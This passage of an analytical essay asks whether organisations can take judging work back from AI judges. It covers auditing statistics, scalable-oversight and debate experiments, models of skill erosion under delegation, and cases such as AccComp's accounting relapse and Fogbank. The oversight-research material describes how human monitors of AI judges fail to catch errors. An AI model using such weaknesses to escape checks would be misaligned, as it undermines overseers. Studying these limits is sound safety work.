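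When faults are rare, a sensible reviewer demands strong evidence before flagging anything, and so misses most of them. In the earlier sample of 1,000 approved changes with 20 faults, the engineer with a sensitivity index (d') of 1.645 caught 10 faults and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound changes. If the engineer instead wanted to make as few total mistakes as possible, the best threshold under the standard model behind d' would catch about 1 of the 20 faults and wrongly flag about one sound change. If half the changes were faulty, the same engineer with the same aim would catch about 79% of the faults. Real reviewers probably adjust less than this calculation assumes, but they also tire and lose attention when almost nothing is wrong, as Bainbridge noted of people who monitor machines.

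A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that an auditor is skilled. If 1% of the changes in a sample are faulty, someone who approves everything has the same 1% error rate as the strong auditor in the table but finds none of the errors in the AI's approvals.

A company can tell its auditors to flag anything doubtful and leave the false alarms to the investigator. It can also add enough known faults that faults are no longer rare. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures a d' like this engineer's with a standard error of about 0.25. If 2% of approved changes were faulty, the company would need to read about 5,000 of them to find 100 natural faults, and the reader would have to miss none. Gan and Gan also suggest giving the AI judge the same cases from time to time, because a fall in its d' would show that it had begun to fail, even if no one had yet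 announced a problem.

Advice on sample sizes is often meant for events more common than faulty approvals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to combining human and AI ratings, suggests at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison. That may be enough to compare two systems' average scores. But if 2% of approved changes are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty changes more often than not.

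### Can AI help people judge what they don't understand?

If AI could help unskilled people judge well, an organisation might not need skilled auditors. AI safety researchers have studied this under the name scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Participants were given questions that a chat assistant could answer better than they could, but not as well as experts, and they could question the assistant freely. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and the others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

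People with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. They answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 57% for people alone and 66% for the assistant with its best prompting. On the story questions the figures were 77%, 49% and 67%. Published estimates for experts were 90% and about 94%, so the assistant closed only part of the gap between unaided people and experts.

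Bowman and colleagues hired only ten people, and they excluded the best performer on each of the two tasks because both of those people had beaten the assistant unaided. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which an auditor in real use would not learn, though scores barely improved with practice. Participants' confidence was also unreliable. On exam questions where the group's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

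Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and suggested a simpler explanation for the gain on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. Participants who exchanged more messages with the assistant were right less often, which fits, though hard questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. If this explanation is right, participants contributed knowledge the assistant lacked but did little to evaluate its answers, so the benefit would disappear as AI systems come to know what people know.

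Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people know little about, in medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered correctly 75% of the time. In one study, 192 people questioned the AI in a chat. In another, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answer and researched each question online for about 20 minutes, while ten others did the research without seeing an AI answer.

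| Experiment | People without AI | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |

In the chat study, people improved on their own first guesses but did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Total accuracy also overstates their skill as auditors, because someone who always agrees with the AI scores 75% and finds none of its errors. Accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong is a better measure. Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly, while guessing would give 50%. People caught the AI in a contradiction or worked out the answer by probing it in only 40 of those conversations. An exploratory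 analysis found that people did better on these questions if they had first read the AI's arguments for both answers.

The online research study gave people more time and outside sources, as an auditor is supposed to have. After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people counted any support for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. In the group of ten who worked without AI, the best two answered 90% and 88% correctly, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer. This may be luck in such a small group, but it suggests that an auditor should reach a verdict before looking at the AI's.

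### Better help, and what it still requires

Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 507 non-experts. Two copies of the same advanced model argued over claims about little-known technologies. Judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Advice from a single AI that argued for one side, right or wrong, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

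Debate corrected false beliefs, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. An auditor who errs 42.4% of the time would need roughly 400,000 cases in each sample to notice, by counting disagreements, a rise in the AI's error rate from 1% to 3%. Groups that combined their votes by weight reached 65.3%, still far below the auditors in the earlier table. Debate did not reliably help when the judge was a weaker AI model, which is discouraging for an organisation that hopes to use a cheaper AI as its auditor. Carro and colleagues also describe mixed results in earlier research, in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but did not consistently help otherwise.

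The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 chatbot-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%), and sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. People who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence followed it too often when it was wrong.

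Having people check only the sentences the AI is unsure about works well for producing verdicts but poorly for auditing them. By these figures the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which no person would have checked. An auditor who used the same method would miss more than half of the errors and have no sign that they existed. The audit needs a random sample that includes the confident verdicts.

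The help also lost its value as people improved. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though weaker participants may also have dropped out. The search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made people less accurate. So AI assistance made up for some of the skill beginners lacked, but practice also raised their accuracy. People and AI together beat the AI alone only because people were better than it on some of the cases.

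Jain and colleagues could measure this because more careful human raters had already determined which sentences were accurate. Recchia and colleagues likewise relied on experts in law, medicine and Lojban to confirm their answers. An organisation that has lost its experts would have no confirmed answers for new work, so it couldn't tell whether its assisted auditors were catching the AI's errors or accepting them.

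## Why would lost skill make the handover permanent?

The fourth claim in the irreversibility argument is that even if an audit shows an AI judge failing, the organisation can't do anything about it, because its people have lost the skill to take the task back. People who are out of practice can practise again, so lost skill makes the handover permanent only if something also keeps them from practising.

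Several papers published in 2026 propose that people with weak skills rely more on AI, and that relying on AI weakens their skills further. The papers put this into equations, which makes it easier to see which assumptions make the handover permanent.

### How skill and reliance drive each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, does some of them and hands the rest to an AI. The person's skill s runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The AI's skill a is fixed. The first equation describes how skill changes:

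change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which is larger when people do more of the work themselves (1 − p) and have more left to learn (1 − s). The second is forgetting, which grows with the share of work they delegate and the skill they have to lose. D sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi describe it as a modelling choice, not a finding about how people learn.

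The second equation describes how reliance changes:

change in p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² is the penalty for the person's errors and (1 − a)² is the penalty for the AI's. The person delegates more when the AI does better than they do, which makes the bracket positive, and less when it does worse. The number k sets how quickly they adjust.

Together the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing. They outperform the AI, so they have no reason to delegate, and doing all the work keeps them skilled. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything. The AI far outperforms them, so their results never give them a reason to take work back, and they get no practice that could rebuild their skill.

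Between the two lies a balance point where neither quantity changes. Reliance holds steady only if the person is exactly as good as the AI, so s = a. Skill holds steady only if learning and forgetting cancel out, which gives

p = (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − D)a)

With D = 2, this share is 33% for an AI of skill 0.5 and 11% for an AI of skill 0.8. The balance is unstable, so someone as good as the AI who delegates slightly more than this share will drift towards losing the skill, and someone as good who delegates slightly less will drift towards full skill.

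Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary line runs through this point and divides all starting positions into those that end in full skill and those that end in none. The line slopes upwards, so people with less skill can delegate less before they end up on the side that leads to none. Newcomers are the most vulnerable, since even modest delegation can put them there.

### A better AI puts more people at risk

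Suppose an engineer in the made-up software company has a skill of 0.7 and lets the AI judge 20% of code changes. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the engineer does better than the AI and delegates less and less. The engineer's skill dips slightly and then climbs towards 1, which is full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the same engineer sees that the AI does better, delegates more, gets less practice and falls further behind, eventually losing all skill.

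Huang and Vishnoi show that this holds generally. A more skilled AI lowers the boundary at every level of human skill, so more starting positions end in lost skill. At a = 0.95, the balance point is at 2.6% delegation. If the AI improves over time, someone who was safely below the boundary can end up above it without changing anything.

An organisation may not notice the loss of skill for a long time. People who start out less skilled than the AI can get better results with its help at first, but worse results later, than they would working alone. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, the apparent gain lasts longer when the AI is better, because a person working alone takes longer to overtake it.

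### A fixed rule on delegation removes the trap

The trap disappears if a rule fixes how much people delegate, whatever the results. Only the skill equation is then left, and it has one stable level:

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + D·p)

| Share delegated | Skill settles at (D = 2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 |

Delegation still reduces skill, and a rule that allows a lot of delegation reduces it a lot. But skill recovers when the organisation lowers p, the share of reviewing it delegates. If a team that had delegated 80% of its reviewing dropped to 20%, its skill would rise from 0.11 back to 0.67, however long it had stayed at the lower level. Recovery isn't especially slow either. If the team stopped delegating entirely, its skill would climb from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 3 units of the model's time, while falling from 0.5 to 0.1 under full delegation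 takes about 5.

So in this model, forgetting makes the handover permanent only when reliance on the AI is allowed to follow performance. A company can avoid this by setting a quota for human review, which an individual deciding task by task usually can't do. But the quota has to stay in place even when the AI beats the staff. A manager who relaxes it each time that happens is letting reliance follow performance again, as in the second equation. Even a manager who plans ahead may do this, since in Gan and Gan's model a better checker reduces the loss from letting human skill shrink.

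Huang and Vishnoi also examine weaker measures that shift the boundary without removing it. One adds a perceived penalty to every delegated task, for instance by making people aware of the practice they are giving up. In the model, this has the same effect as making the AI worse. A penalty of 0.21 per task makes an AI of skill 0.8 as tempting as one of skill 0.5, which raises the balance point from 11% to 33%. Another measure makes people more quickly delegate less when they see the AI do worse than they do.

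### How well the model fits judging

The model assumes that an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores the work, so people know whether they or the AI did better. An organisation with an AI judge often has no such evaluator, because the AI was meant to fill that role. People then act on how good they think the AI is. Huang and Vishnoi find that overrating the AI enlarges the region that ends in lost skill. If engineers believe that an AI of skill 0.5 has a skill of 0.8, the balance point falls to 11%, as it would if the AI were that good. The engineers would end up with no skill of their own and a poor AI judge.

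The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practising unaided eventually reaches perfect skill and overtakes the AI, which is why delegation always does worse in the end in the model. That assumption is doubtful for tasks such as approving loans, where human judgment was never very accurate. If practice would have raised people's skill only to 0.6 and the AI's is 0.8, handing over the task improves the verdicts even in the long run, though the organisation still loses its ability to cope without the AI.

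People may also learn from the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi add this learning to their model, the bad outcome leaves people with some skill instead of none. If people learn from the AI at half the rate at which they forget, full delegation to an AI of skill 0.8 leaves them with a skill of about 0.27. Reading an AI judge's explanations might therefore preserve part of the ability to judge, but in this model people can still get stuck at low skill.

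Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate D and k from records of delegation and unaided tests, but they illustrate the method with invented data and did not fit the model to real behaviour. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, reports changes in the direction the model predicts. The share of participants who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, while confidence in checking answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. But confidence is a poor measure of skill, and participants may simply have learned how hard AI output is to check.

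### A threshold at 0.85?

Park and colleagues, whose reading of pilots' failure rates came up earlier, make much bolder claims. They say that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of full capability, that the loss is practically irreversible, and that making people do 20% of tasks without AI would largely prevent it. Their model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's. With the same letters, its equations are:

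change in s = α(s + e)(1 − s)(1 − p) − β·s·p

change in p = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δ·p]

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number e, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even if they have no skill. In the second equation, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's skill and their own, and δ is social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

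The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. With an AI below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with an AI of 0.85, at 0.16 with an AI of 0.90 and at 0.05 with an AI of 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold where average skill falls most steeply, and it stayed between about 0.83 and 0.93 when they varied the other settings one at a time.

However, the simulated people all started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work. In another of their analyses, people start at 0.95 and delegate 2%, and they keep nearly all their skill with any AI whose quality is below 1. Without random variation, the equations have a stable high-skill outcome at AI qualities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.99. Park and colleagues explain that chance fluctuations in the simulation push people over the boundary earlier. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends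 on where people start and how much chance the simulation allows, as well as on how good the AI is.

It is also uncertain how the threshold applies to real AI systems. Park and colleagues divide a model's score on four tests, including a medical licensing exam and a bar exam, by the score of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86 on this scale, so they place it at the edge of collapse. But people delegate according to how well the AI does their own work, and exam scores are weak evidence of how well it reviews a company's code, for example. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

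### Slow recovery is an assumption of the model

One assumption in Park and colleagues' model nearly guarantees the permanence that they write "emerges mathematically" from the equations. In their skill equation, the speed of learning is proportional to s + e, so people with almost no skill learn almost nothing however much they practise. This is reasonable for someone who tries to learn advanced surgery without basic surgery, but schools and employers routinely train people who start with no skill in a category of judgment. The assumption fits better when a whole profession has lost its teachers as well as its practitioners.

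Even with this assumption, recovery is faster than the paper claims. According to its supplement, people who start with no skill and stop using AI would need about 2,000 steps to reach a skill of 0.5. That figure appears to assume that learning continues at its initial speed, but learning accelerates as skill returns. The paper gives 77.8 steps elsewhere, and solving the equation directly gives about 92. Under full delegation, skill takes about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05.

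The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegates judging to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. No choice of time unit makes both halves of that claim true. If 92 steps lasted two centuries, a decade would be fewer than five steps, and full delegation would remove only about an eighth of people's skill in that time.

### The data do not test the trap

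Park and colleagues estimated a forgetting rate for each of four fields, using one result per field. The results were a 17% deficit among students who had used GPT-4, the 21% relative fall in adenoma detection in Poland, an estimated 30% decline in spatial memory among users of satellite navigation, and the 38% of pilots who failed a task. Any formula with one adjustable number can match one result exactly, so the matches are not evidence for the model. Park and colleagues concede this, and say the comparison is valuable because it uses the same equations across different fields.

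The students did worse than classmates who had not used GPT-4, which suggests that they learned less, not that they forgot something they once knew. Neither the Polish study nor the pilot study established how much skill people had lost.

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also models two stable outcomes, but it has better evidence for its forgetting rate. It uses the 189 data points that Arthur and colleagues pooled, although most came from laboratory studies.

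None of this work measures how quickly people relearn. Park and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 1 when they estimated forgetting in the four fields, but used 0.05 in the simulations. Whether a handover can be reversed depends heavily on the learning rate.

The model's largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation across 102 results. But the researchers had no data on how much mathematics pupils delegated, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. Having internet access is very different from letting a machine do your mathematics, and access rose nearly everywhere during those years, along with much else that could affect test scores. The researchers also put the internet access figures directly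 into the equation for skill and left out the equation for delegation. The test therefore can't show whether people delegate more as their skill falls, which is what creates the trap.

### What 20% practice achieves in the model

Park and colleagues report that making people do 20% of tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability". In their simulations, with the AI set at 0.9, this means that average skill ends at 0.305 instead of 0.159. People who started at 0.8 would still have lost more than 60% of their skill, and 0.305 is well below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as necessary for resilience. Only 40% practice got above that level, and only slightly (0.528).

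The simulations also assume that AI can do only about 70% of the tasks, so people keep some practice even without a rule requiring it. If an AI could do everything and people delegated 80% of the work, the skill equation would leave them with less than 1% of full skill at the paper's standard learning and forgetting rates. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with D = 2, they would keep 11%. In both models, more practice preserves more skill, but an organisation can't use either to determine whether keeping 20% of the work for people is enough.

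### Return can be hard even if anyone can relearn

In both models, people with very little skill learn very slowly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, practice steadily improves skill, and beginners improve fastest because they have the most to gain. The population still has two stable states, one in which everyone works unaided and one in which everyone uses AI.

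In this model, people work either with AI or without it. Occasionally they look at a colleague and may copy that person's choice, and they are more likely to do so if the colleague's work is worth more. Unaided work is worth as much as the person's skill, which is 1 for an expert, while work done with AI has the same fixed value for everyone. A population of experts takes up AI only if that fixed value is above 1.

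Going back is much harder. The first person to stop using AI has almost no skill, so their work is poor and colleagues have little reason to copy them. They improve with practice, but may return to AI before they are good enough to copy. Lambiotte shows that the population goes back only if the average skill of people who stop using AI, measured over the time they go without it, exceeds the value of work done with AI.

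A population that relies on AI goes back to human judging only if the AI's work is worth less than a certain limit. That limit depends on how long people stick with a way of working, relative to how long skills take to adjust. If they typically stick with it for 40% of that time, the limit is 0.32 of the value of an expert's work. A population of experts would never adopt an AI worth half as much as an expert, but a population that already relied on it would keep it. If people stick with a way of working twice as long, the limit rises to 0.49. Faster forgetting does not change the limit, because people who rely on AI have already lost their skill by the time they might go back. The limit rises only if people relearn faster or stick with a way of working longer.

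Lambiotte describes the lost skill as a cost of switching away from AI that grows the longer people have used it. A temporary discount could therefore have lasting effects. Suppose AI work is normally worth 0.6 after allowing for its price, and a period of very low prices raises that to 1.1. The experts adopt AI and, if the low prices last long enough, lose their skills. When the price goes back up, the value returns to 0.6. No expert would have adopted AI at that value, but the population keeps using it.

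People in Lambiotte's model compare today's results and never plan ahead, whereas a company can order a team to work unaided for six months and accept poor results in the meantime. The model therefore describes a profession or a market, where nobody can give that order, better than it describes a single company. For a company, the same mechanism makes return difficult but not impossible, which is the weak sense of "cannot".

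A profession-wide loss of skill might also make the AI worse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which a doctor who works through a difficult case also adds a little to what all doctors know. AI answers the question without adding anything, so shared knowledge shrinks as doctors do less of this work. The AI's advice then gets worse too, because it draws on the same knowledge. In the model, this collapse happens only if people sharply cut their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. How sharply they would cut it has to be measured, and may well differ between kinds of judgment.

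### A handover can stick without any loss of skill

An organisation may also be unable to take judging back even if its people judge as well as ever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to stop an AI system, and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative. Lost skill is one possible reason for this, but the software company could have several others.

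The most obvious obstacle other than lost skill is the amount of work. Reviewing 120 changes a week at ten minutes each took 20 hours, or less than two hours per engineer. If coding agents now produce 1,200 changes a week, reviewing them all would take 200 hours, or five of the twelve engineers working full time. Even if the engineers are as skilled as before the handover, there are no longer enough of them. Such shortages can arise without an AI judge. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%. Each chair's load went from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

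Cost and speed make the shortage harder to fix. If the company has already spent its savings from AI review, perhaps on lower prices, it has to find that money again to hire reviewers. If it has promised customers same-day fixes, returning to human review could break that promise. A competitor that keeps its AI judge would be cheaper and faster during the change, and customers might not notice a difference in quality until much later.

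Laws and contracts can make the handover harder or easier to reverse. A customer's contract could require an automated check on every change, or a court could treat a hospital that overruled an accurate AI more harshly than one that followed it. The EU's AI Act, however, requires organisations that use high-risk systems, once those duties apply, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, so complying with it would not guarantee that anyone is ready to take over.

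Habit can also keep a handover in place. The social-pressure term in Park and colleagues' model has this effect, although they don't present it that way. With their standard settings, people delegate more whenever the AI's skill plus the share of work already delegated exceeds their own skill. If half the work already goes to an AI of skill 0.5, even people with a skill of 0.95 will delegate more. If nearly everyone delegates nearly everything, they will continue to do so even if they have lost no skill and are much better than the AI.

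These causes need different remedies than lost skill does, but outsiders can find it hard to tell them from lost skill, because in every case the company says it can't manage without the AI. Retesting the engineers without AI on old cases, with as much time as they need, would show whether they have lost skill. If they do as well as ever, the company needs more reviewers, more money or slower releases. If they do worse, it also has to retrain them, and the longer that takes, the more the other obstacles will cost it.

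## How hard has it been to recover a skill after automation?

Retraining can take a long time, as a Finnish company found when it withdrew software that had done part of its accounting for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the company, under the pseudonym AccComp, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and interviewed its staff again before publishing *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

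The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things a business owns for years, such as machinery, buildings and cars. Each year the business writes off part of what it paid for them, and the amount it writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. Suppose a machine cost €100,000 and its owner writes off €10,000 in the accounts and €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward until the two sets of figures agree again. Finnish law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

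AccComp did this work for client firms. In 2008 it installed a program that calculated the write-offs, recorded the differences and produced a report in the tax agency's format. The accountants entered the purchase prices, chose the methods and submitted the reports, which they were legally responsible for but barely checked. In 2015 managers replaced this program, which still worked, and the main accounting system with a single new one to simplify the company's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel.

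The accountants asked for the missing functions but could not say exactly what the old program had done. AccComp left out a function that somebody had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the one that recorded the differences. Clients' balance sheets stopped matching, and the company had to call in consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing figures and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said that AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

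### The two accounts differ on who noticed

| | 2018 account | 2023 account |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Finnish IT services firm, almost 1,000 employees | Northern European accounting firm, nearly 1,000 employees |
| Time with the program | Over a decade | Seven years, 2008 to 2015 |
| Who noticed the errors | The accountants | The tax agency and clients |
| One newer accountant | Had never had the skill | Knew the standard cases but had no deep knowledge |
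| Interviews | 18 | 25 |

These are the same company, which sells both digital services and outsourced accounting, so either label is reasonable. The later dates are probably more reliable because they are based on more interviews and include the year of installation. The newer accountant also seems to be the same person, since several of her quotations match.

The disagreement about who noticed the mismatch matters more. If the accountants did, they could still recognise an error they didn't know how to fix. If the tax agency and clients had to point it out, AccComp could no longer check its own work and depended on outsiders to do it. Both accounts may be partly true, with outside questions leading the accountants to look for the cause.

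The employees lost the ability to do one specialised task, but retellings tend to exaggerate the loss. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, an interview with two of the researchers, writes that employees could no longer perform "core accounting tasks". Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed only four people who had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested those four before, during or after the program's use, so the evidence is what they and their colleagues remembered.

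### Why nobody saw the loss coming

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two feedback loops. In the first, which involves individual accountants, the program took over a tedious job and did it well, so the accountants relaxed. They stopped following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with the tax rules and checking the reports. As their skill faded, the task became harder to do by hand and the program became more attractive.

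The second loop involved the managers, who saw no reason to insist on training because the program saved time and brought no complaints. They had made one accountant responsible for attending the supplier's courses and passing on what changed. The courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody assessed their skills. One accountant remembered not paying attention during internal training because the rules were already "thought out behind the software".

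The accountants also lost feedback once the program was producing the reports. Tax officials used to send back questions about errors and unclear entries, which showed the accountants where they had gone wrong. Those questions nearly stopped, and the program supplied answers to the few that still came. One accountant pasted these answers into her replies.

Explanations did not help much. The program could show at the press of a key how it had reached a figure, but the accountants seldom looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that having explanations available may have encouraged people to rely on the program, because they felt they could always look something up later. Reading an AI judge's reasons may therefore not be enough for staff to keep their own judgment.

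The loops are an interpretation of interviews, and the researchers did not measure the strength of any link. Practising accountants who were shown the diagram found it relevant to their work, which shows only that it is plausible. The diagram resembles the models in which weaker skill leads to more reliance, with the managers' lack of concern as an extra cause. The loop ended when an unrelated decision about IT brought the loss to light, not because anyone at AccComp decided to restore the skill.

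### What recovery took

The accountants wanted the automation back, but their managers refused because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge, rather than a computer system. The head of the unit, who knew the task well, was surprised when an accountant could only tell her that a figure came from the program's report. The one accountant with up-to-date training disliked the decision and left the company soon afterwards.

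The rest relearned the work by opening old client files in a version of the program that still ran offline and rebuilding its calculations in Excel to see how it had reached its figures. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp held workshops on example cases, sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time made attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals for future staff and paid the supplier's consultants to help with the hardest cases.

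AccComp's accountants were still struggling in November 2016, when the researchers first interviewed them, but by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. So after relying on automation for seven years, they took roughly two years to improve clearly, and they may still not have regained their old level. Neither account gives the money or hours spent on recovery. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected the accountants to understand the whole process.

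AccComp had advantages that an organisation whose AI judge failed might lack. The old program was reliable, so the accountants could use its past reports as correct worked examples. If a company withdraws an AI judge because it judged badly, staff who study its old verdicts will learn to repeat its mistakes. Kahneman and Klein warned about this kind of misleading feedback. AccComp could also still open the old program and hire its makers. A company that rents its AI judge over the internet could lose access to it when the contract ends, and its supplier might not be able to explain how the model reached its verdicts.

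The tax agency also helped because it could tell AccComp when a report was wrong. The made-up software company has only customer complaints to alert it to mistakes, and an organisation that grades essays may have no outside authority to correct it.

### Being out of practice is different from never having learned

Of the two accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed most closely in 2018, one had forgotten how to do fixed-asset accounting by hand, and the other, who started after the program arrived, had never learned.

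Someone who has lost a skill should relearn it faster than a beginner learns it, because they remember roughly what the task involves and what a correct result looks like. The AccComp case can't confirm this, since the two accountants learned side by side and the researchers did not compare their progress. The formal models leave out this difference. Huang and Vishnoi represent skill as a single number, as do Park and colleagues, so a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same score improve at the same speed. If lapsed experts do relearn faster, these models underestimate how quickly the generation that handed the task over could recover, but not how quickly later generations could learn.

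The software company could measure the difference by having its seven older and five newer engineers review old code changes with known faults, telling them after each one what they had missed, and counting how many changes each group needed to reach the same d'. Twelve people are too few for a precise answer, but a large difference would probably show.

Newcomers who never learned the skill need someone to teach them. At AccComp, the consultants, the course teachers and the head of the unit could teach it because other people had kept doing the work by hand. We can therefore learn very little from AccComp's recovery about a profession that has lost its teachers as well.

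### The US government had to relearn how to make Fogbank

An institution can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. The standard example, which did not involve automation, is Fogbank. This is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for the US Navy's submarine missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped, and needed it again when it began refurbishing the warheads. Fox News quoted an explanation of the loss from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the report, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

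The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, and spent $69 million dealing with problems in making Fogbank. That is about 3% of the roughly $2.1 billion it spent refurbishing all its warheads and bombs between 2003 and 2008.

Observers disagreed about what the delay showed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* linked the delay to long-standing worries that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that the auditors had found bad management, not missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the agency only had to make Fogbank a priority. The campaign group also noted that people had used the loss to argue for designing new warheads.

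The auditors' findings support part of each view. GAO reported that the agency knew from the start that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, so the loss was real. But the agency had planned for this by deciding to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, the agency didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed the substitute only at a late stage. GAO concluded that the agency might have avoided the delays and extra costs if it had carried out the plan. The $69 million therefore reflects both lost knowledge and poor management.

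The agency recognised its gap before it needed the material, whereas AccComp recognised its own only after it had sent out wrong figures. That difference may be the more useful lesson for an organisation with an AI judge.

### What remains after an AI system is withdrawn

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly treat switching off an AI system as the end of the matter. "AI debris" is his term for what stays behind, and he sorts it into six kinds. Three of them affect an organisation that wants to judge for itself again:

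- Capability debris is lost human skill. Frimpong's test is whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system.
- Procedural debris is a way of working that still assumes the system's output exists. The software company would have this problem if it kept promising same-day releases after it had switched off its AI reviewer.
- Data debris is records that still contain the system's classifications. If the company labelled old code changes as sound because the AI reviewer had approved them, it could not safely use those labels to retrain or test its engineers.

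Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing an AI system that includes preserving a record of its decisions, assessing how much judgment staff have lost, and naming someone responsible for the remaining problems. He doubts that organisations would follow it voluntarily, since they would be gathering evidence against themselves, and suggests that regulators or large customers should require it. An organisation would do better to assess its staff's judgment while the AI is still running, when it can still change its plans if the results are bad.

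Frimpong's paper adds little evidence that skills stay lost. One of its two cases is a tool for rating job applicants that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no public account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgment. The other case is a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. Its well-documented consequences include false accusations against about 26,000 families, but not effects on officials' skill. On the difficulty of getting skills back, Frimpong cites the 2018 account of AccComp.

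The colonoscopy studies don't show how hard it is to recover a lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors had no measurable loss to recover from, and the Polish data end while the doctors were still using the software.

### What "irreversible" can mean

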